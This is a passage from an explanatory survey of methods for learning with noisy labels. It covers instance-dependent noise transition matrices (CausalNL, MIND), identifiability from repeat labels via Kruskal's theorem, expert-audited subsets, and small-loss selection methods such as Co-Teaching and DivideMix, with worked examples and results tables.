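The CausalNL method fits all the factors at once. One network predicts the class from the image, and another summarises everything else about the image in a short list of numbers, 25 in most of the experiments. A third network redraws the image from the class and the list. Because the list is too short to describe the image fully, the class has to carry useful information. A fourth network predicts the recorded label from the redrawn image and the class.

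Redrawing images can separate them into groups, but it cannot show which group is "cat". To match groups to labels, Yao and colleagues use Co-Teaching, in which two networks each select small-loss examples for the other to learn from. The method therefore assumes that small-loss examples are mostly labelled correctly, in addition to the causal assumption.

On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, CausalNL reached 77.4% accuracy, and the next best method reached 50.4%. At 20% noise, its lead was less than half a percentage point. This fits the argument that the images help most when the labels are poor. Yao and colleagues left a proof of identifiability to future work. The assumption that the label causes the image fails for some tasks. When people rate photographs as attractive or unattractive, for example, the image causes the label, and the way images cluster need not match the ratings.

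Later work has extended the causal approach. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proposes another causal method for estimating the matrix. It also tests CausalNL on clothing images under six combinations of noise type and level, and CausalNL's accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 90.8%. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) applies the approach to networks of linked items, such as users who follow each other. The recorded links can be wrong as well as the labels, so the model needs extra hidden variables, including one for the true relationships.

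### How the early methods fared in later tests

Cheng and colleagues reran the part-dependent and Bayes-label methods alongside their own. The table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 50% artificial noise.

| Method | Original test | Forward correction with one matrix, same test | Cheng and colleagues' test | Forward correction with one matrix, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-dependent noise | 54.0% | 40.8% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
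| Bayes-label transitions | 60.3% | 52.3% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Manifold regularisation | – | – | 73.8% | 65.9% |

Both earlier methods lost their lead over a single matrix, and they also did worse than it on CIFAR-10 at 10%, 20% and 30% noise. They still did better on photographs of house numbers, scoring 88.1% and 86.9% at 40% noise against 83.2% for the single matrix.

Differences in training are a likely reason for the reversal. With 10% noise, a network without any correction scored about 74% in the two original papers and 88.9% in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Xia and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained without adding altered copies of the images, which left more room for any aid to training to improve accuracy. The large gains in the original papers are therefore weak evidence that per-input matrices beat a single one.

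### MIND

AI models now produce many of the labels that other models learn from, and these AI labellers make systematic errors. A model that confuses walls with curtains will probably do so wherever the surfaces look alike. Ren (2026), in *MIND*, argues that such errors fall into a limited number of "error modes", such as errors at the edges of objects or on thin structures.

If z is the error mode, Ren assumes that the recorded label depends only on the true class and z. The noise matrix is then

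T(x) = ω₁(x)T⁽¹⁾ + ω₂(x)T⁽²⁾ + … + ω_K(x)T⁽ᴷ⁾

where ωₖ(x) is the probability that x belongs to mode k, and T⁽ᵏ⁾ is the basis matrix for that mode. The formula has the same form as the one for part-dependent noise, but the weights come from the classifier itself and change as it learns. Ren uses 16 modes. With 13 classes, the basis matrices have 16 × 13 × 12 = 2,496 free entries.

A trained model usually gives the same input the same label every time, whatever its true class. If T(x) describes only that input, its rows are all identical, with a 1 under the model's label and 0 elsewhere. This matrix has no inverse, and the label adds no information about the true class beyond what x already provides. For model-made labels, T(x) is therefore useful only as an average over similar inputs, which the error modes provide.

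MIND divides the classifier's feature list into 16 equal slices, one per mode. Each mode's weight depends on how strongly its slice responds to the input. An extra term in the loss makes features within a slice more alike and features in different slices less alike, so the slices specialise.

MIND estimates each basis matrix from the share of inputs with recorded label j among those the classifier assigns to class i. Inputs with a higher weight for mode k count more towards that mode's matrix. A moving average smooths these shares across training batches. MIND then trains the classifier by forward correction with the combined matrix.

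Because the counts use the classifier's predictions in place of true classes, they can miss errors that the classifier has copied. Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 doors "wall", and the classifier has learned the same mistake on 20 of them. It then predicts "door" for 80, of which 10 have the label "wall". The estimated error rate is 12.5% instead of 30%, and the other 20 doors count as correctly labelled walls.

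#### The identifiability theorem

Under the conditions of Ren's theorem, the noisy labels determine the basis matrices and the weights, apart from the order of the modes. Each mode must have a region of feature space where inputs certainly belong to it. Each basis matrix must be invertible, and it must be diagonally dominant so that correct labels outnumber errors. The proof sketch recovers each basis matrix from its own region, then uses these matrices to find the weights everywhere else.

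The first step does not follow from these conditions. Every input within a region has the same matrix, so the noise is class-conditional. Class-conditional noise is not identifiable without anchor points or a similar assumption. In the earlier example with noisy posteriors between 0.1 and 0.9, perfect labels and 10% flips both fit the data, and both noise matrices are invertible and diagonally dominant. The first step would follow if each region had anchor points for every class.

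The second step has a similar gap. With 13 classes, the noisy posterior at an input gives 12 known values, but the clean posterior has 12 unknowns and the 16 weights add 15 more, so the basis matrices alone are not enough to find the weights. Ren's appendix analyses what happens when the regions are slightly impure, but it does not complete either step of the sketch.

A separate result is that, if T(x) varies smoothly, the error from using K modes is at most of order K^(−1/D), where D is the number of independent ways in which the noise varies. Halving this bound takes twice as many modes if D is 1 and 16 times as many if D is 4. Ren argues that D is small for 3D scenes because errors follow a few simple shapes, such as edges and flat surfaces.

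#### Results on labels from models

The task in Ren's main tests is to assign a class, such as "chair" or "floor", to every point in scans of indoor scenes. The training labels came from three existing 3D networks, with error rates of roughly 20%, 35% and 40%. The score for a class is the number of points in it under both the predicted and true labels, divided by the number in it under either. The table gives the average score over classes, as a percentage, for two collections of scans.

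| Method | S3DIS, 20% | S3DIS, 35% | S3DIS, 40% | ScanNet, 20% | ScanNet, 35% | ScanNet, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.5 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| Bayes-label transitions | 62.4 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 64.8 | 39.9 | 36.5 |
| CA2C (no noise matrix) | 64.5 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 |
| MIND | 66.5 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 40.0 |

MIND scored highest in every column, 0.7 to 2.0 points above the best competing method. The Bayes-label method scored about the same as no correction.

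Another test used labels from OpenSeg, a model that matches parts of images to text descriptions. OpenSeg scored 43.2% on S3DIS. A network trained on its labels scored 44.2% without correction, 48.4% with CA2C and 51.3% with MIND, so a student trained only on its teacher's labels can score well above the teacher.

The most direct test of this view compares one matrix with 16. On S3DIS with 40% errors, MIND scored 34.1% with a single matrix, 37.4% with 16 matrices but no loss term to separate the slices, and 40.6% with that term included. About half of the gain therefore came without the loss term. The rest came from reshaping the features, which might help a classifier even if the noise estimates were no better. In an appendix test, MIND scored 38.4% with 16 modes in what seems to be the same setting as the 40.6% result. Ren does not explain this gap of about two points, which is larger than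 MIND's lead over CA2C in that setting.

Ren also used artificial noise on CIFAR-100, where the true matrices are known. With 40% of labels wrong, MIND's matrices had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.35 for the Bayes-label method and 0.42 for forward correction with one matrix. Their accuracies were 46.2%, 43.5% and 34.1%, respectively. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite order for the last two methods on the same images at the same noise rate, with 59.4% for the Bayes-label method and 62.2% for the single matrix. The rankings evidently depend a good deal on how researchers generate the noise and train the networks.

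### The assumption does the work

Critics of per-input matrices object that the data cannot determine the matrix for each input, so the estimate depends on the assumption. The flip probabilities of inputs a and b from the first section can serve as two error modes. The first has ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, and the second has ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3. A new input has a noisy posterior of 0.45. If it belongs to the first mode, its clean posterior is (0.45 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.7, and the best prediction is "positive". If it belongs to the second, its clean posterior is (0.45 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.25, and the best prediction is "negative". The labels for this input fit both cases equally well, so the prediction depends entirely on the rule that assigns the weights.

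Researchers who propose these methods criticize each other's assumptions. Xia and colleagues describe earlier assumptions as hard to verify. Yao and colleagues say the same of part-dependent noise, and Cheng and colleagues argue that mixing a few fixed matrices oversimplifies T(x).

Artificial benchmarks might seem to settle the matter, but they often have the methods' assumptions built in. Xia and colleagues published a procedure for generating noise along with their method:

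1. Give each image an error rate, drawn at random from a bell curve around the target rate.
2. Multiply the image's pixels by random numbers, fixed for its true class, to get a score for every wrong label.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives the highest scores most of the probability. Scale them to add up to the image's error rate, and draw a label.

If an image is a weighted average of parts, its scores in step 2 are the same weighted average of the parts' scores. This is close to the part-dependent assumption, but not exact, because softmax is nonlinear. Similar images also get similar scores, as manifold regularisation assumes. Yang and colleagues added a cap on the error rate, which their selection rule requires. Cheng and colleagues and Yao and colleagues also used the procedure, as did *ε-Softmax* (2025).

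The procedure also leaves out the main reason to expect noise to vary. Step 1 ignores the image, so a clear photograph is as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one. Since each image gets only one label, the data look exactly as they would if every image had the average error rate. Only the choice of wrong label depends on the image. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, the highest random score is usually far above the second, so nearly all of an image's error probability falls on one wrong class. That class becomes more likely than the correct one once the error rate passes one half. This probably explains why accuracy falls so steeply near 50% noise in these papers, and why methods look most impressive there.

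Islam and colleagues instead generate noise with a visible cause. They degrade images, have several trained classifiers label them, and use one of those labels, chosen at random, as the noisy label. At about 48% noise, the distance between the label probabilities from this method and those of human annotators was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for an older benchmark that uses imperfect classifiers on undamaged images. The mildest weather effects and changes in brightness or contrast came closest to human uncertainty. Islam and colleagues did not test any method that estimates noise matrices, so it is unknown how per-input matrices would perform on this noise.

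### The reply

Defenders can answer that using a single matrix is also an assumption, and a stronger one, because both the part-dependent model and MIND reduce to class-conditional noise when all the basis matrices are equal. Someone who rejects structural assumptions on principle must also reject the single matrix, which leaves only ignoring the noise or collecting more labels. Per-input methods are therefore not uniquely speculative, but their weights can still be wrong, and separate estimates can be less accurate than an average when data are limited.

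The better evidence for estimating a matrix per input comes from noise that nobody generated to suit a method. On Clothing1M, the best single-matrix method in these papers' comparisons reached 71.0% accuracy, while the four earlier per-input methods reached 71.7% to 73.4% without training on verified labels. MIND's tests on model-made labels are stronger evidence because they compare one matrix with 16 inside the same method.

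These results support letting the matrix vary, but they don't show that modelling the noise is the best way to handle it. On Clothing1M, Cheng and colleagues measured 74.7% accuracy for DivideMix, which uses no noise matrix and treats labels that look wrong as missing. Adding their matrices to DivideMix raised this to 74.8%. On Food101N, a set of web photographs of dishes, the same addition raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%. The methods that estimate T(x) also assume that a more accurate T(x) leads to a more accurate classifier, which Feng and colleagues question.

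## The view that more labels must be collected

Methods that estimate a separate matrix for each input rely on assumptions that one noisy label per input cannot confirm. Supporters of a fourth view conclude that anyone who needs T(x) must collect more information, usually by having several people label the same input. Crowdsourcing projects often do this already to combine the labels into a cleaner one. Liu and colleagues argue that the pattern of agreement between repeat labels also reveals the noise.

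### From one label to three

An input with a noisy posterior of 0.7 may be a certain positive with 30% of its labels flipped, or an ambiguous input with η = 0.7, ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ ≈ 0.233. A second label makes these cases distinguishable. For the certain positive, both labels are positive with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. For the ambiguous input, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.233² ≈ 0.583. The ambiguous input's probability is higher because both labels depend on the same uncertain true class, which makes them agree more often.

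In general, the two-class case has three unknowns: η, ρ₊ and ρ₋. Write a = 1 − ρ₊ for the chance that a true positive gets a positive label, and b = ρ₋ for the chance that a true negative does. If the labels are independent given the input and its true class, the chances that one, two and three labels are all positive are

m₁ = ηa + (1 − η)b

m₂ = ηa² + (1 − η)b²

m₃ = ηa³ + (1 − η)b³

Two labels give only the first two equations, which are not enough to determine three unknowns. The first two rows below are an example from Liu and colleagues. The third row satisfies the same two equations but gives the opposite prediction.

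| η | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.361 | positive |
| 0.8 | 0.242 | 0.070 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.348 | positive |
| 0.4 | 0.043 | 0.396 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.387 | negative |

A third label separates them. Here a and b are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, where s = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and p = s·m₁ − m₂. In the first row, s = 0.0756/0.0756 = 1 and p = 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16, so the solutions are 0.8 and 0.2. Then η = (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7.

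The equations do not determine which solution is a. Exchanging the names of the classes gives a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and η = 0.3, with the same distribution of labels. The usual assumption that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1 makes a the larger solution. With more classes, it is enough to assume that each class's most common label is the correct one.

### Kruskal's condition

The general result builds on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. It concerns a hidden variable, here the true class, and several observed variables that are independent once the hidden one is fixed, here the labels. The theorem uses the Kruskal rank of a noise matrix, which is the largest number r such that any r of its rows are linearly independent. In plain terms, it measures how many classes one can compare before the labels of one class look like a blend of the others' labels. With K classes and p labels, the noise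 matrices and the class probabilities are identifiable, up to renaming the classes, if the Kruskal ranks of the p matrices add up to at least

2K + p − 1

Liu and colleagues call a label informative if T(x) is invertible, which makes its Kruskal rank K. Three informative labels have a total Kruskal rank of 3K, which meets the required 2K + 2 for any number of classes. Two labels total 2K, one short of the 2K + 1 required for two. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this shortfall alone does not prove that two labels are too few. The proof is in the first two rows of the table. Three independent, informative labels per input are therefore necessary and sufficient to identify T(x) in general.

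Counting unknowns gives the same answer for ten classes. The noise at one input has 99 unknowns, while one label supplies 9 known values, two supply 54 and three supply 219.

The requirement that labels be informative matters more as the number of classes grows. If annotators cannot tell wolves from huskies at all, the two rows are identical and the Kruskal rank is 1. The ranks of p labels then add up to p, which is too small however many labels these annotators provide.

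Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, object that an invertible matrix is hard to guarantee when there are many classes. They conclude that, without this assumption, each input needs 2K − 1 labels, which is three for two classes, 19 for ten, and 1,999 for WebVision, a web-scraped dataset with 1,000 classes. The two results are compatible. If the rows of the matrix are merely different from one another, the Kruskal rank is at least 2, and the condition 2p ≥ 2K + p − 1 gives p ≥ 2K − 1.

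### Where the theorem does not apply

Kruskal's theorem requires every class to have some probability at the input. If a picture certainly shows a cat, all its labels come from the cat row of T(x), so we cannot learn from them how often people would call it a cat if it were a dog. In the two-class formula, m₂ − m₁² equals η(1 − η)(a − b)², which is zero when the class is certain, so s is undefined. The missing rows do not affect the prediction for that picture, but T(x) remains unidentified there.

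A single photograph has the same limitation, even if everyone who sees it is uncertain of its class. Its true class is the same for every label, so a thousand labels for it still come from one row of T(x). The probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃ describe many examples that share η and T(x) but differ in their true class, so estimating these probabilities requires pooling similar examples, just as it does with one label per input.

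Pooling can break the independence assumption. Suppose a group of X-rays all show pneumonia. Annotators always label the sharp half correctly, but each annotator misses the pneumonia in 40% of the blurred half. Then m₁ = 0.8, m₂ = 0.68 and m₃ = 0.608. The equations give a = 1, b = 0.6 and η = 0.5, which would mean that half the patients are healthy and that annotators call 60% of the healthy patients ill. This happens because annotators misled by the same blur agree more often than independent ones would, and in the equations only a difference in true class can account for the extra agreement. Liu and colleagues assume independence given the input as well as the class, so blur does no harm if it is the same throughout the group, but in practice nobody can guarantee that it is.

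Labels from similar AI models are riskier still. If three models always give the same answer and 70% of their answers are positive, all three probabilities are 0.7. The solution is then a = 1, b = 0 and η = 0.7, so the labels appear perfect whatever their real error rate. Liu and colleagues warn that labels from several trained networks are likely to be dependent, because the networks learn in similar ways.

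Even when every assumption holds, estimating the noise precisely is much harder than identifying it. For the first row of the table, estimating η to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,770 examples with three labels each, or 5,300 labels, by a standard large-sample calculation. A dataset of 50,000 images can be divided into about 28 groups of that size.

### Substitutes for repeat labels

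Zhu, Song and Liu's method, described earlier, treats the labels of an image's two nearest neighbours as its second and third labels. This assumption, called clusterability, meets the conditions of the three-label theorem if the three images share both their true class and their noise matrix. Liu and colleagues try to prove that the images share their true class, but their proof covers datasets in which every input appears at least three times, so that the nearest neighbours are exact copies, and photographs seldom repeat. The proof also understates the chance of failure, because it allows the rarest input to have an expected count of just over four, and an input with that expected count appears fewer than three times in about 24% of datasets. The CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier support the assumption better, although it held less often as the noise increased.

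Image features can also stand in for labels. If a network's image features are independent of one another given the class, each feature provides another observation of the class. Liu and colleagues prove that, with K classes, one informative noisy label and K such features identify the matrix of a group that shares it. When nobody knows which inputs share a matrix, their result requires 2GK − 1 features for G groups, or 39 for two groups and ten classes.

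They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 30% of each class's labels moved to one other class. With features from a network trained on the noisy labels, the average error per matrix entry was 0.145, barely better than the 0.16 from setting every entry to 0.1. With features trained to be independent, the error was 0.037. Ordinary features learned without labels gave 0.044, so most of the gain came from keeping the noisy labels out of the feature training.

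Nguyen and colleagues create extra labels artificially. They estimate an image's label distribution from its own label and those of its neighbours, then draw at least 2K − 1 new labels from the estimate. In the less computationally demanding version, which they use, the draws are independent, so they add no information beyond the estimated distribution. If that distribution gives "positive" a probability of 0.7, two drawn labels are both positive 49% of the time, whether the image is ambiguous or is certainly positive with 30% of its labels flipped. The method was competitive with leading alternatives in their experiments, but its performance comes from the neighbours and the other modelling assumptions, since artificial labels do not meet the requirement for repeat labels.

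*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* proposes collecting a score with each label, equal to the probability that the label is correct. A positive label has a score of 0.9 if the input is the ambiguous one above, and 0.64 if it is instead the probable negative with η = 0.45 from the earlier table of explanations. A positive label's score is 1 both for a certain positive and for an ambiguous input with perfect labelling. Only a negative label distinguishes these two cases, because its score is 0 for the certain positive and 1 for the ambiguous input.

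With the scores for both possible labels, c₊ and c₋, the clean posterior follows directly:

η = c₊η̃ + (1 − c₋)(1 − η̃)

In most datasets, each input has one label and therefore at most one score, so the other score has to be estimated. The bigger difficulty is getting accurate scores. An annotator who gives a negative label to an input that is certainly positive would have to report zero confidence in that label. People who make a mistake usually don't know it, so their sense of certainty is a poor substitute for the score the formula needs.

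### A small verified set

In many fields, experts can check a small part of a large dataset. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu and colleagues combine n noisy examples with n₀ audited ones, for which they have both the noisy label and an expert's label. The audited examples show labelling errors directly, so this approach needs neither repeat labels nor anchor points. For two classes, it works as follows:

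1. Estimate the noisy posterior η̃(x) from the large dataset and the flip probabilities from the audited one.
2. Calculate the threshold (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x))/2 for each input, as in the first section.
3. If the noisy posterior is further from the threshold than a safety margin, give the input the label on its side.
4. For inputs within the margin, either ask an expert or draw a label at random from the estimated clean posterior. The random labels change at every pass through the data, so the classifier does not learn an uncertain guess as if it were a fact.
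5. Train the final classifier on the result.

The safety margin has to cover the errors in all three estimates, and these errors depend heavily on the type of noise. The table gives upper bounds on them, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds assume that the share of inputs with η within t of one half is at most proportional to t. Here d is the number of input dimensions, p measures how smoothly the probabilities vary, k measures their intrinsic complexity, and r is 2p/((2p + k)(d + 1)).

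| Quantity | Class-conditional noise | Instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the flip probabilities | n₀^(−1) | n₀^(−r) |
| Added classification error with random labels | n₀^(−1) + n^(−r) | n₀^(−r) |
| Added classification error with expert labels | none | none |

"Added" means on top of the rate for n clean labels, which is n^(−2h/(3h + 2(d − 1))) for a decision boundary of smoothness h.

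Under class-conditional noise, halving the error in the flip probabilities takes four times as many audited examples. Under instance-dependent noise with p = k = 1 and only ten dimensions, the guarantee requires 2³³ times as many, or about 8.6 billion. Real data may require far fewer examples than this bound, but it shows that even verified labels provide little information about an unrestricted T(x).

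The two types of noise differ in how many inputs need an expert, even though expert labelling looks equally good for both in the last row. The bound on the share of inputs that need an expert shrinks like n₀^(−1/2) plus a term in n under class-conditional noise, but only like n₀^(−1/33) in the instance-dependent example.

In simulations with instance-dependent noise, Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 noisy examples, each with 100 features. In one problem the class depended on two of the features, and in the other it depended on the distance from the origin. The table shows how far the error exceeded that of the Bayes classifier, in percentage points.

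| Training data | Two features, n₀ = 1,000 | Two features, n₀ = 2,000 | Distance, n₀ = 1,000 | Distance, n₀ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited examples only | 15.6 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Noisy examples only | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Framework with random labels | 8.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Framework with 500 more expert labels | 7.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Framework with experts for the whole margin | 6.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
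| 5,000 clean examples | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without further expert labels, the framework often only slightly outperformed the better of the two simple options. In the distance problem, it beat noisy training by 0.4 points with 1,000 audited examples, and audited training by 0.2 points with 2,000.

Zhu and colleagues also tested it on 26,684 chest X-rays. Automatic text extraction had mislabelled 12.6% of them, and radiologists had checked them all. Training used 70% of the images with noisy labels and 10% with verified ones. The F₁ score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia predictions that are correct, was 0.37 for noisy training and 0.56 for the framework with random labels. But the AUC, which measures only ranking, was 0.863 for noisy training and 0.860 for the framework. Training that ignored the noise ranked the X-rays equally well, so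 most of the improvement must come from a better threshold. The main results used one pair of flip probabilities for all X-rays, and estimating them for each X-ray gave comparable scores.

### A matrix for each annotator

Repeat labels usually come from different people, whose error rates differ. Kruskal's condition allows each label to have its own matrix, but estimating a matrix for each annotator and input multiplies the number of unknowns. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, count at least r × n × K² parameters for n examples with r labels each and K classes. For 50,000 images with three labels each and ten classes, that is 15 million. Each annotator also labels only a small part of the dataset.

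Li and colleagues deal with this by pooling information across annotators. They first infer the best label for the clearest examples and train one network on everyone's labels to output an average matrix for each input. They then adjust only the network's last layer for each annotator, using that person's labels. Finally, they compare the adjusted layers and correct each annotator's estimates using those of similar annotators. They report better results than competing methods on synthetic and real crowdsourced labels. Like the Bayes-label method it builds on, the approach is weakened by learning the noise from inputs that labellers seem to find easy. It is also hard to tell which annotators are similar to someone who has given few labels.

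*Label Correction of Crowdsourced Noisy Annotations with an Instance-Dependent Noise Transition Model* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2023) uses the matrices to infer each input's true class. For every class, the method multiplies the prior probability by each annotator's probability of giving their recorded label if that class were true. It selects the class with the highest product if that product exceeds every other by a chosen factor.

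Suppose two novices label a picture "cat" and an expert labels it "dog". The novices are right 60% of the time and the expert 95%. With equal priors, "cat" scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and "dog" scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The method therefore outputs "dog", while a majority vote would give "cat".

Guo and colleagues learn the matrices from likely anchor points. They prove that the estimates approach the true matrices as the number of anchor points grows, if the true matrices follow their model. That model adds an annotator's effect to the true class's effect and converts the sum into label probabilities with softmax. With two classes, the log-odds of a "positive" label at a given input therefore differ between true positives and true negatives by the same amount for every annotator. Annotators can differ in how readily they say "positive", but not in how well they tell the classes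 apart. The model therefore cannot represent the expert and novices in the example, although the rule for choosing a class would work with matrices from another source.

### Finding inputs with unusual noise

Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, assume that each annotator has one matrix for most inputs, while a minority of inputs, the outliers, have different noise. They show that the outliers cannot be identified from one annotator's labels, even with unlimited data and a known limit on how many outliers there are. The identity solution described earlier also fits perfectly here, with no outliers.

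Having several annotators makes outliers detectable because, for an ordinary input, all the annotators' noisy posteriors must imply the same η. For example, if the first annotator's noisy posterior is 0.1 + 0.6η and the second's is 0.2 + 0.7η, ordinary inputs lie on the line segment between (0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.9). An input at (0.4, 0.8) is off the line, since the first value implies η = 0.5 and the second implies η ≈ 0.86, although an ordinary input could produce either value alone. With M annotators and K classes, ordinary inputs occupy a K-dimensional part of an MK-dimensional space, so a random deviation is unlikely to stay inside it.

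However, errors with a common cause may leave an input on the line. If blur moves a clearly positive input from (0.7, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.55), it stays on the line and looks like an ordinary ambiguous input. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu assume that such cases do not occur.

Under further conditions, they prove that their method finds every outlier and approximately recovers the clean classifier. One version of the theorem needs an annotator who is nearly perfect on each class, as well as near-anchor points. Another needs the clean posteriors of ordinary inputs to be sufficiently spread out. Their error bound also requires the total number of labels to be large relative to the number of outliers. If 5% of inputs are outliers and three annotators label everything, the dataset has 60 labels for each outlier, whatever its size. The guarantee is therefore strongest when outliers are very rare. The method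 improved outlier detection and accuracy in their experiments, but it does not estimate the noise matrices of the outliers it finds.

### More labels per example or more examples

The best way to spend a fixed labelling budget depends on what the labels are for. If the noise does not change the best decision and images are free, it is better to label new examples than to relabel old ones. For example, if every label has a 30% chance of being flipped, a majority vote of three independent labels is wrong 21.6% of the time. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the error rate, so voting roughly halves the number of examples. But each example then needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises by about 50%. Labelling new examples is better at any flip rate below one half, because three-label voting never reduces the number of examples by more than a factor of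 2.25. Relabelling is better if the examples themselves are expensive, as with biopsies.

Voting can also increase labelling errors where the most common label is wrong. Input b from the first section is probably negative but has a noisy posterior of 0.54. If three labellers each independently answered positive with that probability, the majority would be positive 56% of the time.

If the noise changes decisions, repeat labels are valuable for estimating it, but not every input needs them. Three labels for each input in a representative sample can be enough, and the rest of the budget can go to new examples with one label each, as long as the noise is the same in the sample and the new examples.

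Expert labels may be a cheaper way to get the same information. In the example with η = 0.7 and 20% flips, estimating η to within 0.05 took about 5,300 crowd labels, at three per example. Counting true classes directly takes about 323 verified labels, so expert labelling is cheaper if each verified label costs less than about 16 crowd labels. The direct count also does not depend on crowd workers making independent errors.

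The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are less informative about budgets than they appear, because the methods seem to have used different numbers of expert labels. They compare the framework with ALC, an earlier method for choosing which labels experts should correct, and let each request expert labels for 10% of the data. In the distance problem with 1,000 audited examples, the framework's excess error was 4.6 points and ALC's was 7.6. But ALC scored the same with 1,000 and 2,000 audited examples, so it evidently did not use them. That gave the framework 1,500 expert labels in total to ALC's 500. A fair test would hold the total cost fixed while varying the number of examples, the labels per example and the share that experts verify.

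## The view that wrong labels should be found rather than modelled

Repeat labels and expert checks cost money, and most datasets have neither. Supporters of a fifth view try to find the wrong labels among those already recorded. If 40% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels were wrong and someone could identify them all, 30,000 correct labels would remain, enough to train a good classifier without a noise matrix. The other 20,000 images could get new labels or serve as unlabelled data. This approach needs no anchor points or assumptions about how T(x) varies, but it does need some sign that a label is wrong. Most methods use the network's loss on that label.

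### Why networks fit correct labels first

A large network can eventually memorise every label in its training set, but it usually fits the correct ones first. The small-loss rule relies on this order and treats the examples that the model fits early or easily as correctly labelled.

The order arises because each step of gradient descent depends on the average gradient over many examples. Suppose 100 dog photographs look so alike that an early network gives the same output for all of them, and 80 are labelled "dog" and 20 "cat". With only two classes and a starting probability of 0.5 for "dog", each "dog" label pushes the score for "dog" up by 0.5 and each "cat" label pushes it down by 0.5. The total is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30 upwards. The score rises until the pushes balance at a probability of 0.8, where 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8.

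All 100 labels started with a loss of 0.69. The correct ones now have a loss of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and the wrong ones −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. To fit the wrong labels as well, the network has to use details that distinguish each of those 20 images from the rest. This takes longer because few other examples change the network's weights in the same direction.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) supports this explanation with experiments on ImageNet. The gradients of examples that a network learns early are more closely aligned with one another than those of examples it learns late. A network trained on hard examples classified only 17% of easy examples correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy examples. This counts against the rival explanation that networks learn simple rules first and that easy examples are the ones far from the decision boundary, since a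 network trained on hard examples should then also do well on easy ones. For mislabelled data, *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites a 2020 proof for linear models and a later finding that, in neural networks, the gradients of correct and wrong labels oppose each other at the start of training.

### Co-Teaching, DivideMix and CORES

Co-Teaching, which Han and colleagues published in 2018, trains two networks side by side. From each small batch of training images, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them. A single network that chose its own examples would tend to repeat its mistakes, because training on a wrongly labelled example lowers its loss and makes the network more likely to pick it again.

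The user has to decide in advance what share of each batch to drop, usually by estimating the noise rate. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, point out that the noise rate differs between batches. If 40% of all labels are wrong, a random batch of 128 images has 51 wrong labels on average, but anything from about 40 to 62 is common. Always dropping 51 would therefore often remove correct labels or keep wrong ones, even if every wrong label had a higher loss than every correct one.

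Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, estimate the division from the losses of the whole dataset and keep the rejected images as unlabelled data:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the labels, for 10 passes over CIFAR-10 or 30 over CIFAR-100.
2. Calculate one network's loss on every example and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. The curve with the lower mean stands for correct labels. An example's clean probability w is the probability that it belongs to this curve, given its loss.
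3. Give the other network the examples with w of at least 0.5 as labelled data, and the rest as unlabelled images.
4. Blend each label that remains with the network's prediction, giving the label a weight of w. For the unlabelled images, use the average prediction of both networks.
5. Train on mixtures of pairs of images and their labels, then go back to step 2 for the next pass.

Suppose an image has the label "dog" and w = 0.8, but the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog" and 0.7 to "cat". In the blended label, the probability of "dog" is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. DivideMix then sharpens the label by squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of "dog" to 0.97. A lower w would give the network's prediction more influence.

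When Li, Socher and Hoi replaced half of CIFAR-10's labels at random, DivideMix reached 94.6% accuracy at its best epoch and plain training reached 79.4%. Finding the wrong labels accounts for only part of this gain, because mixup, which trains on mixtures of image pairs without looking for wrong labels, reached 87.1%. With 20% of labels replaced, mixup was half a percentage point behind DivideMix.

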